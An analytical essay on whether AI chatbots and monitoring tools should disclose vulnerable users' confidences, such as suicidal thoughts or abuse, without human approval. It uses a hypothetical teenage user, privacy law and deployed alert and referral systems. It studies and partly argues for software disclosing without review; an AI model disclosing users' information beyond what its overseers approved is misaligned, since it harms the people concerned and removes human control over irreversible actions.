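# Whether AI systems should decide on their own to disclose sensitive information about vulnerable people

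## Disclosure decisions, confidentiality and degrees of human involvement

A disclosure decision is the choice of whether to pass on information about a person, to whom, how much of it and when. Doctors, therapists and teachers have long faced this choice when someone in their care confides a danger, and law and professional ethics limit what they may reveal and what they may withhold. Chatbots, monitoring software and care devices now receive much of the same information, and some can send it to a parent, a carer, a clinician or the police. People disagree about whether software should ever do so without a person approving each disclosure. The disagreement matters most for vulnerable people, who may need help they cannot arrange for themselves but may also suffer most when information about them reaches the wrong people.

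In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old girl in California opens a support chatbot on her phone at 11.40 on a school night and writes that she has been thinking of ending her life. A few messages later she adds that her mother's partner hits her, most recently on Sunday. She does not mention a suicide method or date, or say whether her mother knows about the hitting. Her mother and the partner are both at home, asleep. The account's only contact is her mother's phone number, which the girl entered a year ago, before the partner moved in. She asks the chatbot not to tell anyone.

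The service has to decide whether to disclose anything and, if so, to whom, how much and when. It could contact her mother, a school counsellor, a crisis team, the police or the county's child protection agency. It could share the whole conversation, share the suicidal thoughts but not the hitting, or just ask someone to check on her. It could do this tonight, in the morning, or once she has agreed. These choices depend on one another, so nobody can say whether the chatbot should tell without specifying the recipient and the content. For example, asking the mother to look in on her daughter is very different from sending a transcript that names the partner to a phone he may pick up.

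Software that scans the conversation may add a flag, an automatic mark that the text may show a risk. A flag sends no information outside the service. If the service then texts the mother, it has sent an alert, which is a disclosure to a parent, carer, clinician or chosen contact that is meant to bring care. If it reports the partner to the police or to child protection, and they had not asked, it has made a referral. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI companies' published policies, distinguishes alerts, which mainly lead to care, from referrals, which can turn a conversation into an investigative lead or evidence. The distinction is a little less clear in the girl's case, because a report to child protection is also meant to bring her care, but it opens a state inquiry into her family that she cannot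 call off. Showing her the number of a crisis line is not a disclosure, since no information about her leaves the conversation.

### Vulnerability

A vulnerable person is less able than most to protect their own interests because of age, illness, impaired capacity, crisis or dependence on others. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023), an ethics paper on mental health chatbots, describes vulnerable populations as people susceptible to exploitation and harm, with few resources and diminished autonomy. Diminished autonomy is a reason to disclose, because other people may have to act on the person's behalf. A 15-year-old girl, for example, cannot easily find a psychiatrist, move out or get a court order, so adults have to do these things for her, and they can't if they don't know about her situation. But because she is also susceptible to harm, it matters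 which adults are told. Those she lives with are best placed to act immediately, yet if one of them hits her, telling them could put her in more danger.

The same is true of a man with dementia who tells a care device that his son, the contact on file, is taking his money. Dependence makes a good disclosure more valuable and a bad one more harmful. A person's vulnerability therefore does not by itself favor disclosure or silence, but it makes a mistake in either direction more harmful than it would be for an adult who can leave the house, change doctors or hire a lawyer.

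### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and developed in 2010, offers one way to judge a disclosure. It holds that sharing information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. The number of people who learn the information therefore doesn't determine whether, or how seriously, privacy was breached. The theory describes any flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared (for example, in confidence, with consent, or because a law requires it). Changing any one of these creates a new flow, which needs its own justification.

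In the invented case, the girl is both the sender and a person concerned. The partner is also a person concerned, though he has confided nothing and has no chance to answer. The recipients are the chatbot and the company that stores the text. The girl shares two types of information, suicidal thoughts and an account of violence. The transmission principle, as she understands it, is that she will get a reply and nobody else will find out what she wrote.

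Each later step changes who receives the information or what it is used for. When detection software reads her messages, the purpose shifts from answering her to finding risks. When a member of staff reads them, a human also receives them. An alert informs her mother and ends the promise of confidentiality. A referral informs the state and probably adds her name and address. Officials may later use the record to prosecute somebody, which is a different purpose from keeping her safe. Cheon and colleagues compare every stage with the original conversation, rather than with the stage just before it, because small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step looks large.

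Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe a contrasting hypothetical case. Jane, an adult with depression, starts using a chatbot on her therapist's recommendation, after the therapist explains that the chatbot will report any major change in Jane's mood. Some months later Jane shows signs of suicidal thinking, and the therapist receives an alert and calls her. The information is similar to the girl's, but the therapist already knows Jane's history and owes her confidentiality, and Jane agreed to the arrangement months before the crisis. The disclosure would be much harder to defend if Jane had not agreed to it and the alert went to a parent instead of the therapist.

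The theory's weak point for chatbots is that it presupposes settled norms, which do not yet exist. Cheon and colleagues admit this. They adopt a baseline on which a company uses conversations only to produce replies and must justify any further use, and they present it as a moral choice, not a finding about what users expect. They then look for guidance in three older settings: confidential counselling, online posts and private messages. The choice of comparison matters because companies monitor and remove public posts under their own rules, whereas a counsellor keeps confidences except in narrow circumstances. For a product offered as support, counselling seems the closer comparison, even though no professional with a duty of confidentiality is present. It still leaves room for some disclosure, because counsellors have never been able to promise complete confidentiality.

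### When professionals may or must break a confidence

Some exceptions to confidentiality permit disclosure, and others require it. The best-known exception that permits it is in the United States federal health privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Paragraph (j) of *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows but does not require a health provider to disclose information without the patient's consent if the provider believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety, and that the recipient is reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat.

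*What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), leaves that judgment to clinicians and says officials would not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief. Another HHS answer, *Does HIPAA permit a provider to disclose PHI about a patient* (PHI is protected health information), explains that the threat may be to the patient herself and that family members and police can both be suitable recipients. For lesser concerns, a provider may generally inform a minor's parent or guardian, subject to state law. If the girl had been talking to a human therapist, federal privacy law would rarely have prevented a call to her mother, but the therapist would still have had to decide whether the call was wise.

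Two details of the rule matter especially for vulnerable people. A provider may tell police about a patient's admission of a violent crime to help them find him, but not if he made the admission in counselling or therapy. The rule thus separates disclosure to prevent harm from disclosure to punish. A provider that reports the abuse of an adult must normally inform the victim promptly. It need not inform the victim's personal representative if it reasonably believes that the representative is the abuser and that informing him would be against the victim's interests. Child-abuse reports fall under a separate paragraph that lacks this provision.

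The Supreme Court of California considered a duty to disclose in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The parents of Tatiana Tarasoff had sued over her killing by Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the university's hospital in Berkeley. According to their complaint, Poddar had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a woman whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no further action be taken. The psychologist had disclosed the threat to the police, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.

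The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to that person. Depending on the case, a therapist might fulfil this duty to protect by warning the victim or someone likely to tell her, notifying the police, or taking some other reasonable step.

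The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are more often wrong than right. The majority answered that the law requires only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that some unnecessary warnings are acceptable because others will save lives. Part of this answer rests on the claim that a warning does little harm. The judges contrasted it with locking a patient up, and called the damage it does to the patient uncertain and conjectural. That part of the argument is much weaker where the warning itself may lead to something drastic, such as armed police at the door or a beating. Justice Mosk, who concurred only in part, accepted a duty where therapists had predicted violence but would not have held them liable for failing to predict it.

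The majority also did not want therapists to report threats routinely, noting that patients in therapy voice many threats and carry out few. In a much-quoted line, the court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Under the ruling, a therapist should disclose only when necessary to avert danger to others, and should do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as possible.

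California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Under Civil Code section 43.92, reproduced with its history in the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012), a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The psychotherapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Since 2013 the statute has referred to a duty to protect instead of a duty to "warn and protect", though the legislature declared that only the name had changed. A separate provision, explained in *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence* by the state's association of family therapists (CAMFT), requires psychotherapists to give the police such a patient's identity within 24 hours. Lior (2026) counts 29 states with a mandatory duty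 to warn or protect, 17 that only permit a therapist to disclose, and four with neither, in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, which also argues for a comparable duty on AI companies.

None of this would apply to the girl's case, because she threatens nobody else. If she had written that she was going to stab her mother's partner, a human therapist in California would have had a duty to protect him. As it is, child abuse law would bind the therapist.

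Every US state has a law requiring some people to report suspected child abuse. *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (Children's Bureau, 2023), a federal survey of state statutes, finds that most states list the professions whose members must report, about 17 states require everyone to report, and any person in any state may do so. Reporters must give the facts behind their suspicion but do not have to prove abuse, and in many states doctors cannot cite patient confidentiality as a reason not to report. In California the threshold is reasonable suspicion, which means that a reasonable person in a similar position, drawing where appropriate on training and experience, would suspect abuse (Child Welfare Information Gateway, 2023). Under *California Penal Code Section 11166* (2021), the reporter must telephone the agency immediately or as soon as practicable and send a written report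 within 36 hours.

A human therapist in this conversation would have been allowed to tell someone about the suicidal thoughts if she judged the threat serious and imminent, and required to report the hitting to the authorities. Chatbots are not on California's list of mandated reporters. The list does include computer technicians, but only for sexual images of children that they come across at work. In states where every person must report, a company employee would seem to fall under the law just by reading the flagged conversation, while software that had already read it would not.

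Duties to disclose can require judgment, because a trigger such as "reasonable suspicion" has to be interpreted, and triggers differ a good deal between rules. Duties may therefore be less suited to automation than they appear, even though they don't leave somebody to decide whether to disclose, as permissions do.

| Rule | Effect | Severity | Imminence needed? | Identifiable victim needed? | What to pass on |
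|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal health privacy rule, 164.512(j) | May disclose | Serious threat to health or safety | Yes | No | The minimum necessary |
| Stored Communications Act, emergency exception (email and similar services) | May disclose | Death or serious physical injury | Yes, an emergency that allows no delay | No | Communications relating to the emergency |
| California Civil Code 43.92 | Must protect | Serious threat of physical violence | No | Yes | The threat |
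| California child-abuse reporting law | Must report | Known or reasonably suspected abuse or neglect | No | Yes, the child | The facts behind the suspicion |

Cheon and colleagues use the harm-prevention rules to build a standard for referrals by AI companies. It always requires that the harm be serious and that the company share only the minimum information. It normally also requires that the harm be imminent and the target identifiable, but it allows exceptions because a user who describes buying a weapon and preparing an attack may name neither a date nor a victim. The girl's messages indicate serious harm, and she is clearly the person at risk, but it is doubtful that the harm is imminent because she has given no plan.

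The minimum necessary is the hardest condition to apply to her because it varies with the recipient. A child protection worker needs to know about the hitting, a crisis clinician probably needs both facts, and her mother may need to hear only that her daughter is not safe alone tonight. *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy* (Miner, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a strict obligation for clinicians to share only what effective treatment and safety require. Forwarding the whole transcript does not meet that obligation, even when the decision to disclose is sound.

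These older rules do not expressly require a human to make the decision, and Cheon and colleagues list human review before a referral as their own addition. But the rules depend on a good-faith belief, professional judgment, or what a trained person would reasonably suspect. In California, the duty to report child abuse is personal, so an employer may not direct a worker to leave the report to a supervisor. This wording could simply reflect a time when only humans were available to make these judgments, or it could require an identifiable person to take responsibility for the disclosure. Existing law does not settle which reading is right for software.

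### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement in an AI system's disclosures is a matter of degree. The OECD (2021), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, grades AI systems by their "action autonomy", or how far they can act without a person. A system at the lowest level has no action autonomy and only supports a human. In the girl's case, it would flag the conversation for a reviewer, who would read it, decide everything and place any call herself.

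With low autonomy, a human is in the loop and must approve each disclosure before it takes effect. The software might draft a text to the mother, but it would not be sent until a reviewer approved it. With medium autonomy, a human is on the loop, which means the system discloses by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With high autonomy, the human is out of the loop. Nobody reviews the text or can stop it before it reaches the mother, and the company's staff may learn of it only afterwards or never.

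The middle position, with a human on the loop, is less stable for disclosures than for many other uses of AI. In a worked example, the OECD (2022) classes credit scoring as medium autonomy, with a human on the loop. This makes sense because a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can usually grant it the next day, but a disclosure can't be undone once the mother's partner has read it. A person monitoring the system can stop a message only before it arrives, so if the text leaves within a second of the flag, the human is out of the loop whatever the company calls the arrangement. To keep someone on the loop, the service has to hold the message for a few minutes and send it only if nobody stops it, which means it is also sent if nobody looks during that time.

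Engineers and managers choose the threshold at which the software acts, and that choice is open to criticism. But they choose it in advance for a whole class of conversations, without knowing, for example, that a girl's mother has a partner who is asleep in the next room. This is different from the role of a human in the loop, who approves individual disclosures.

The degree of human involvement in a disclosure is also separate from whether a human or an AI conducts the therapy. Miner and colleagues distinguish four ways of dividing up therapy: humans only, human therapists with AI assistance, AI under human supervision, and AI alone. A chatbot that talks to patients alone may still send every flagged conversation to a human reviewer, and a tool that monitors a human therapist's sessions could in principle send alerts that the therapist never sees.

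The parts of a single decision can involve people to different degrees. Suppose the service lets software decide whether and when to send an alert, has a member of staff approve the wording, and sends it to the recipient the girl herself chose in the account settings a year ago, when she lived only with her mother.

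## How deployed services divide the decision between software and people

Cheon and colleagues divide the route from a private message to a court file into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. Alerts follow much the same route but go to a parent, friend or clinician instead of the police. Software does almost all the work up to detection and people do most of it afterwards, though companies differ considerably in how firmly they promise this.

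The company stores the text of each conversation, and detection software scans it. At OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, this software includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If the software flags an exchange, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, act against the account or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may detect signs of trouble without fully capturing intent or nuance.

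If the staff then decide to disclose the information, the company loses control of it. Police can give it to prosecutors, and a mother can repeat it to her partner, without the company's permission.

People review only what the software has flagged. A reviewer approves disclosures, but nobody checks the far more numerous decisions not to raise a flag. If the software misses the 15-year-old girl's messages, no reviewer will see them and nobody will hear about her. Even the most cautious of the services below therefore leaves the decision not to disclose largely to software.

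### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact is an optional ChatGPT feature that lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. OpenAI began rolling it out on 7 May 2026. Users must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea) and have a personal account, not one in a shared business or education workspace, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

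The user enrols by choosing another adult in the settings and entering that person's email address and, preferably, phone number. OpenAI sends the contact an invitation that explains the role, and the contact has one week to accept. The feature is inactive until they do. If the contact declines or doesn't respond in time, the user can choose someone else. Later, the user can remove the contact or the contact can withdraw.

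Suppose that some months later the monitoring software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation directly. OpenAI states that without this notice, the conversation will not go to human review and the contact will not hear anything. The user therefore gets a chance to speak first, which is roughly what a considerate therapist would offer. Because the notice depends only on the software's flag, some users will receive it by mistake, but only they and the company will know about it.

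A small team of specially trained people then reviews the conversation. OpenAI promises that "every notification undergoes trained human review before it is sent" and aims to finish in under one hour. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It contains the general reason, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and a request to check in, but no transcript or details of the chat.

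The user chose the recipient at enrolment, and OpenAI fixed the form of the message for everyone. The reviewers decide only whether to send it, and when it goes out depends on how quickly they work. Such a narrow choice is easier to make quickly and consistently, and it protects the user from a reviewer who might share too much. But a reviewer who notices something odd about the contact has no published way to choose someone else.

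The trusted contact also has decisions to make after the reviewers do. The message leaves out whether the user mentioned a method or a time, so the contact has to find out. OpenAI's guidance *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests asking directly about suicide, including whether the person is thinking of doing something today or soon. It advises a contact who cannot reach the user to try another way, consider asking another trusted person to check, and call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. Each of the last two steps tells more people about the user's situation, and the friend or relative who decides to take it knows less about the conversation than the reviewer did.

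The feature also reaches only people who set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported in September that setting it up may be hard for someone in crisis. Someone who finds the feature during a crisis can send an invitation immediately, but has no trusted contact until the other person accepts, which may take minutes or never happen. Trusted Contact works best for people who plan ahead and have someone reliable to ask, and crisis and isolation make both harder.

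### Alerts to parents

The girl is too young for Trusted Contact. If she used ChatGPT and had linked her account with her mother's, a separate system that OpenAI launched in September 2025 would apply. Either of them can invite the other to link accounts, and either can unlink them at any time, although the mother would receive a notice if her daughter did so. The mother cannot read her daughter's conversations.

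OpenAI says that a person reviews every alert ChatGPT's parental controls send about possible self-harm or disordered eating. At the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described a small team of specially trained people who review signs of possible self-harm before OpenAI contacts a parent, and Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) described the same process. OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, still describes human review of serious self-harm concerns before a parent is notified, and it adds signs of disordered eating.

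OpenAI is less clear about who reviews the conversations behind a third type of alert, which tells parents that it has deactivated a teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* said that the same team of reviewers assessed those conversations. The current version says only that review processes for deactivations "may differ". People may still review them, and OpenAI's general description of its enforcement still says that trained staff assess flagged accounts. But parents no longer have a specific promise that someone will read the conversation before they are alerted.

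OpenAI has published no time target for parental alerts. According to a news report carried by the blog Awesome Capital (2025) when the alerts launched, they were expected to arrive within hours of the flag, and OpenAI was working to shorten the delay. That is much slower than the one-hour target for Trusted Contact, though the report is more than a year old.

Meta introduced similar alerts for its chatbot, Meta AI, in July 2026. They go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones. Staff review every chat it flags before an alert goes out. Meta says these reviews will happen "as we continue to improve our detection". The phrase sets no end date,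 but it suggests that Meta uses human review to make up for imperfect software, and that better software might make it unnecessary. OpenAI promises human review without this qualification.

OpenAI and Meta would both rather send a parent a false alarm than miss a real danger. Meta goes further and says it will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. A reviewer there still has to act before an alert goes out, but the rule already settles the ambiguous cases, where the reviewer's judgment would matter most.

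Meta's own descriptions suggest that some of what it tells parents does not pass through a reviewer. Supervising parents also receive an alert if a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. Ortutay's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms* covered these alerts for the Associated Press when Instagram announced them. Meta describes what triggers the alerts but mentions no review. A third channel is a dashboard where parents can see up to ten topics from a teenager's last seven days of conversations with Meta AI, though not the messages themselves, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The teenager sees the same list. Software presumably compiles it, since staff could not approve a running list for every supervised teenager.

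The dashboard passes information about a young person to a parent, and the software appears to decide what the parent learns. This disclosure is easy to overlook because nobody calls the dashboard an alert and it usually reveals little. Human review of alerts therefore does not mean that people approve every disclosure a service makes.

Both companies have also planned for cases where telling a parent may not be enough. In 2025 OpenAI was working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves and does not mention doing so itself. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about an adult's or teenager's chat if suicide appears imminent. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more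 than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the year before it announced this plan. Meta has not said whether a person will approve each referral from a private chat.

In the girl's case, her mother would get a message about a self-harm concern, with a brief description and some resources. The reviewer would also have read about the hitting. But each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and OpenAI describes no way for a reviewer to send the alert to anyone else, so the only published options are to tell her mother or to tell nobody.

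### Referrals to the police

Companies are more specific about alerts than about referrals, even though a referral can end in an arrest. Cheon and colleagues set out eight criteria for a justified referral and checked how far the companies' public documents met them. Each criterion is required, presumptive, or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion cannot be justified. One that fails a presumptive criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. A recommended criterion adds protection, but a referral can be justified without meeting it.

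| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Does the case involve serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does the decision rest on facts in the conversation, does a human review it first, and has the company published the deciding factors? | Required |
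| 5. Appropriate recipient | Do police receive only cases of risk to others, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| 6. Information minimisation | Does the company disclose what types of information it passes on, and pass on only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Control over later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures, and does it tell the user after a referral? | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

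The strength of each criterion partly follows existing law. Cheon and colleagues compared the federal health privacy rule, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require serious harm, so they made severity a required criterion. Only the California rules require an identifiable victim, so they made that criterion presumptive. They departed from this method twice. They made imminence only presumptive, although all three sets of rules contain some version of it, and they made human review required, although none of the rules requires it.

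Human review therefore needs its own justification. Cheon and colleagues give three reasons for it: automated judgments can be wrong, a person should be responsible for the decision, and outcomes such as arrest are hard to reverse. They also draw a comparison to the European Union's data protection law, which provides for human intervention in some automated decisions. These reasons seem to apply at least partly to alerts too, but Cheon and colleagues limit their criteria to referrals and do not argue for extending them.

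In October 2026, the researchers collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three of the researchers judged each company on criteria 1 to 6 and on the two halves of criterion 8, making 48 judgments in all. They left out criterion 7 because only the state can meet it. In the first round, all three agreed on 40 judgments, or 83 per cent. They then changed the rule for reading documents that conflict and judged seven items again, which raised agreement to 41, or 85 per cent. They settled the remaining disagreements by majority, two to one.

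Such agreement shows that the three evaluators applied the guidelines consistently but, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge, not that the guidelines are sound. The evaluators agreed about all six companies on who makes the decision, but about only three on information minimisation.

Of the six companies, only OpenAI states that people decide whether to make a referral. Its staff review cases, investigate the more serious ones in depth using structured criteria, and notify police when they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI does not publish those criteria or say which facts a referral requires, so it meets only part of criterion 4. Meta, Google and xAI say that people may look at conversations but do not connect this with referrals. Anthropic and Microsoft describe the decision only in terms of what the company believes, for example in good faith. None of the six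 promises to tell users after a referral, although five have a policy of notifying users when a government requests their data.

These findings cover what companies publish, and their practice may be better or worse. Anthropic does not promise human review in its documents, yet its staff reviewed the messages that led to a user's arrest in Florida in September 2026. Human review does not always lead to a referral either. For example, OpenAI suspended the account of a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not tell the police. Users can hold a company to a published commitment, but a company that has made none can drop human review without breaking its word.

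The main difficulty in interpreting companies' policies is that they publish narrow safety notices alongside broad privacy policies. OpenAI's safety notice of April 2026 suggests that it tells police only about imminent danger to others, but its privacy policy, updated in September, says it may share data with governments for other purposes too, including protecting its rights and property. OpenAI does not say which document takes precedence. Cheon and colleagues first gave precedence to the broad policy, but later to the specific notice. If the broad policy takes precedence, no company has limited referrals to risks to life or to imminent danger. The finding about who decides is the same under either reading.

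OpenAI may not be the only company that says people decide whether to disclose information. Meta's terms mention dedicated teams and detection systems, and say the company may contact police "based on our assessment". If "our" refers to those teams, Meta also says that people decide. The researchers reject this reading because Meta does not identify who makes the assessment. They describe the text fairly, but the difference they draw between the two companies depends on one vague phrase.

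Cheon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta already specify which conversations their alerts cover and who reviews the alerts. The difficulty of writing such rules therefore can't explain why the rules on referrals are vague. Companies may want flexibility to respond to attacks they cannot foresee, or to limit their liability, and Cheon and colleagues grant that both motives are likely. They still argue that the company should bear the burden of unclear rules, because it takes the conversation out of the private setting.

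### Alerts to clinicians

In clinical designs, the software sends its alert straight to a professional who is already responsible for the patient, and that professional decides whether anyone else should know. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon mention an existing app, Therachat, which collects information on patients' daily moods and gives their therapist an analysis. In their case of Jane, the therapist gets weekly mood reports and urgent alerts.

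Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, apply the idea to trainee therapists. Their system is a research prototype and not a deployed service, but it spells out the division of labour with unusual precision. In many training clinics a senior clinician reviews cases once a week, so a patient's mention of suicide may wait about 72 hours for an expert's attention. The prototype analyses the video, sound and transcript of each session in under 15 seconds and calculates how urgently the supervisor should look at it:

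urgency = (0.40 × risk + 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × (1 − experience)) × (1 + volatility)

Risk is the estimated probability of danger, severity comes from a depression questionnaire, and experience is the therapist's. All three are on a scale from 0 to 1. Volatility measures how sharply the mood shifts during the session. If the score is above 0.7, the supervisor gets an immediate alert. Between 0.4 and 0.7, the session moves up the queue, and below 0.4 it gets routine feedback.

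For a patient with a risk of 0.8, a severity of 0.7 and no volatility, the urgency is 0.74 if the therapist is new and their experience counts as 0.3, and the system alerts the supervisor immediately. If the therapist is a veteran at 0.9, the urgency is 0.59 and the session stays in the queue, even though the patient said the same things. This is a reasonable way to allocate a supervisor's time, but it means the formula includes the designers' judgment about whom to trust.

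If the software recognises talk of suicide or abuse, it skips the formula and triggers an immediate alert. In a test, the prototype identified risk correctly in 63.6 per cent of 22 recorded interviews, with a margin of error from about 41 to 85 per cent. The interviews also differ from real therapy because they came from a research collection in which a virtual agent questioned the participants.

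The supervisor has to make the decision, so it makes sense that the alert gives her the exact lines of the transcript that caused it. She can then disagree with the software before she acts. In ChatGPT and the other consumer services, a reviewer reads the conversation but the person who receives the alert, such as a friend, does not. Here the supervisor is both reviewer and recipient.

The software sends the first alert to the supervisor without anyone approving it. This disclosure is easier to accept than a text to a parent, because the supervisor already oversees the case and the clinic tells patients before their first session that it uses AI tools. A clinician must still decide on any wider disclosure, to a family, the police or child protection, under the duties and permissions that apply to clinicians. The arrangement therefore requires a clinician, but the girl has none, and most people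 who confide in a general chatbot have not been assigned one.

### When no reviewer answers

| | Trusted Contact | ChatGPT alert to parents about self-harm | Meta AI alert to parents | OpenAI referral to police | Prototype by Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Who decides | Trained reviewers | Trained reviewers | Reviewers, while detection improves | Trained staff | Software sends the alert; a clinician decides on anything wider |
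| Who receives | An adult the user chose | The linked parent or guardian | The supervising parent | Police | The supervising clinician |
| What is sent | General reason, no transcript | Type of concern, no transcript | Notice of possible risk, with expert resources | Not specified in the safety notice | The relevant transcript lines and a safety protocol |
| Is the person concerned told? | Yes, before review | Not stated | Not stated | No promise to tell | Told of AI use before the first session |
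| Time target | Under one hour | None published | None published | None published | Under 15 seconds for the analysis |
| If no reviewer answers | No alert, by implication | No alert, by implication | No alert, by implication | No referral, by implication | The alert has already gone; no back-up described |

The last row matters more than the second for judging whether a person really makes the decision. Suppose the software flags the girl's messages at 11.41 and the short-staffed review team has not read them an hour later. One service might hold the alert until somebody reads the conversation, while another might send it when the hour is up. The two services look the same on an ordinary night, when a person reads each flag in time and approves or refuses the alert. After a week of such nights, both could truthfully report that reviewers had examined every case.

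The two rules differ only when nobody acts on an alert. If the alert waits, the human is in the loop. If it goes out anyway, the human is on the loop at best, and out of the loop when nobody is on shift. Suppose the software raises 1,000 flags in a night and the team has time to review 900. Under the first rule, 100 people, some of them in danger, get no alert. Under the second rule, up to 100 families receive a message about a conversation that no person has read.

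OpenAI promises to review every notification before sending it, which commits it to the first rule for Trusted Contact, though it does not say what happens to an unanswered flag. The one-hour target does not settle this, because it describes only how fast the reviewers hope to be, and OpenAI attaches no consequence to missing it. A company could move the decision from people to software by keeping the same target, team and screens and changing only what happens to flags still unanswered after an hour.

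Some devices sensibly use the opposite default. After a hard fall, some watches call for help if the wearer does not respond, because the wearer's silence is itself a sign of danger. But a reviewer's silence usually means that the team is busy, which is no evidence that the girl is in danger or that her mother should get a message.

Waiting for human review can still harm the person in danger. With Trusted Contact, ChatGPT has already told the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. If the flag then sits unread, the user may spend the night expecting a call from a friend who hasn't been alerted, and OpenAI describes no second notice telling the user whether the alert went out. A service could reduce this harm without sending unreviewed alerts by passing unanswered flags to a second team in another time zone, telling the user plainly that it hasn't contacted anyone yet, and showing the crisis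 line again.

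## Urgency and scale as reasons to let software decide

The best reason to let software disclose information by itself is that a reviewer may be too slow. If the team reads the 15-year-old girl's messages an hour after she wrote them, it may approve exactly the right alert when there is nothing left to prevent. Written out with its premises, the argument is:

1. People can prevent some grave harms only if they learn of the danger within minutes.
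2. Human reviewers cannot reliably decide that fast, or cannot read that many conversations.
3. In some of these cases, no step short of disclosure would prevent the harm.
4. Software can recognise these cases accurately enough.
5. Software should therefore sometimes disclose without a person's approval.

One kind of case would be enough to establish this modest conclusion, but it would have to satisfy all four premises. If a good question could avert the harms that unfold in minutes, and the harms that only disclosure could prevent take weeks, each premise would be true of some cases but the conclusion would not follow. The argument also depends on the recipient being able to do something useful in the minutes that remain, and on timely alerts doing more good than mistaken ones do harm.

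Premise 4 depends on error rates, not speed. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that harmful content had sometimes got past its safeguards, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

Urgency also applies to only part of the girl's situation. Her suicidal thoughts may need a response tonight. The hitting is serious, but the last incident she mentioned was on Sunday, and a child protection inquiry takes at least days. A reviewer has time to read about the hitting, and about the man with dementia whose son is taking his money. The argument from urgency therefore supports at most an unreviewed alert about the suicidal thoughts.

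### How long a suicidal crisis lasts

The figures most often quoted for premise 1 come from *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (Simon, Swann and colleagues, 2001), which studied 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston, Texas, who had survived nearly lethal attempts. The researchers interviewed most of them within a week and asked how much time had passed between the decision and the attempt. Twenty-four per cent said less than five minutes, including seven people who said one second. Another 47 per cent said an hour or less, according to *When?*, a page by Harvard's suicide prevention project Means Matter.

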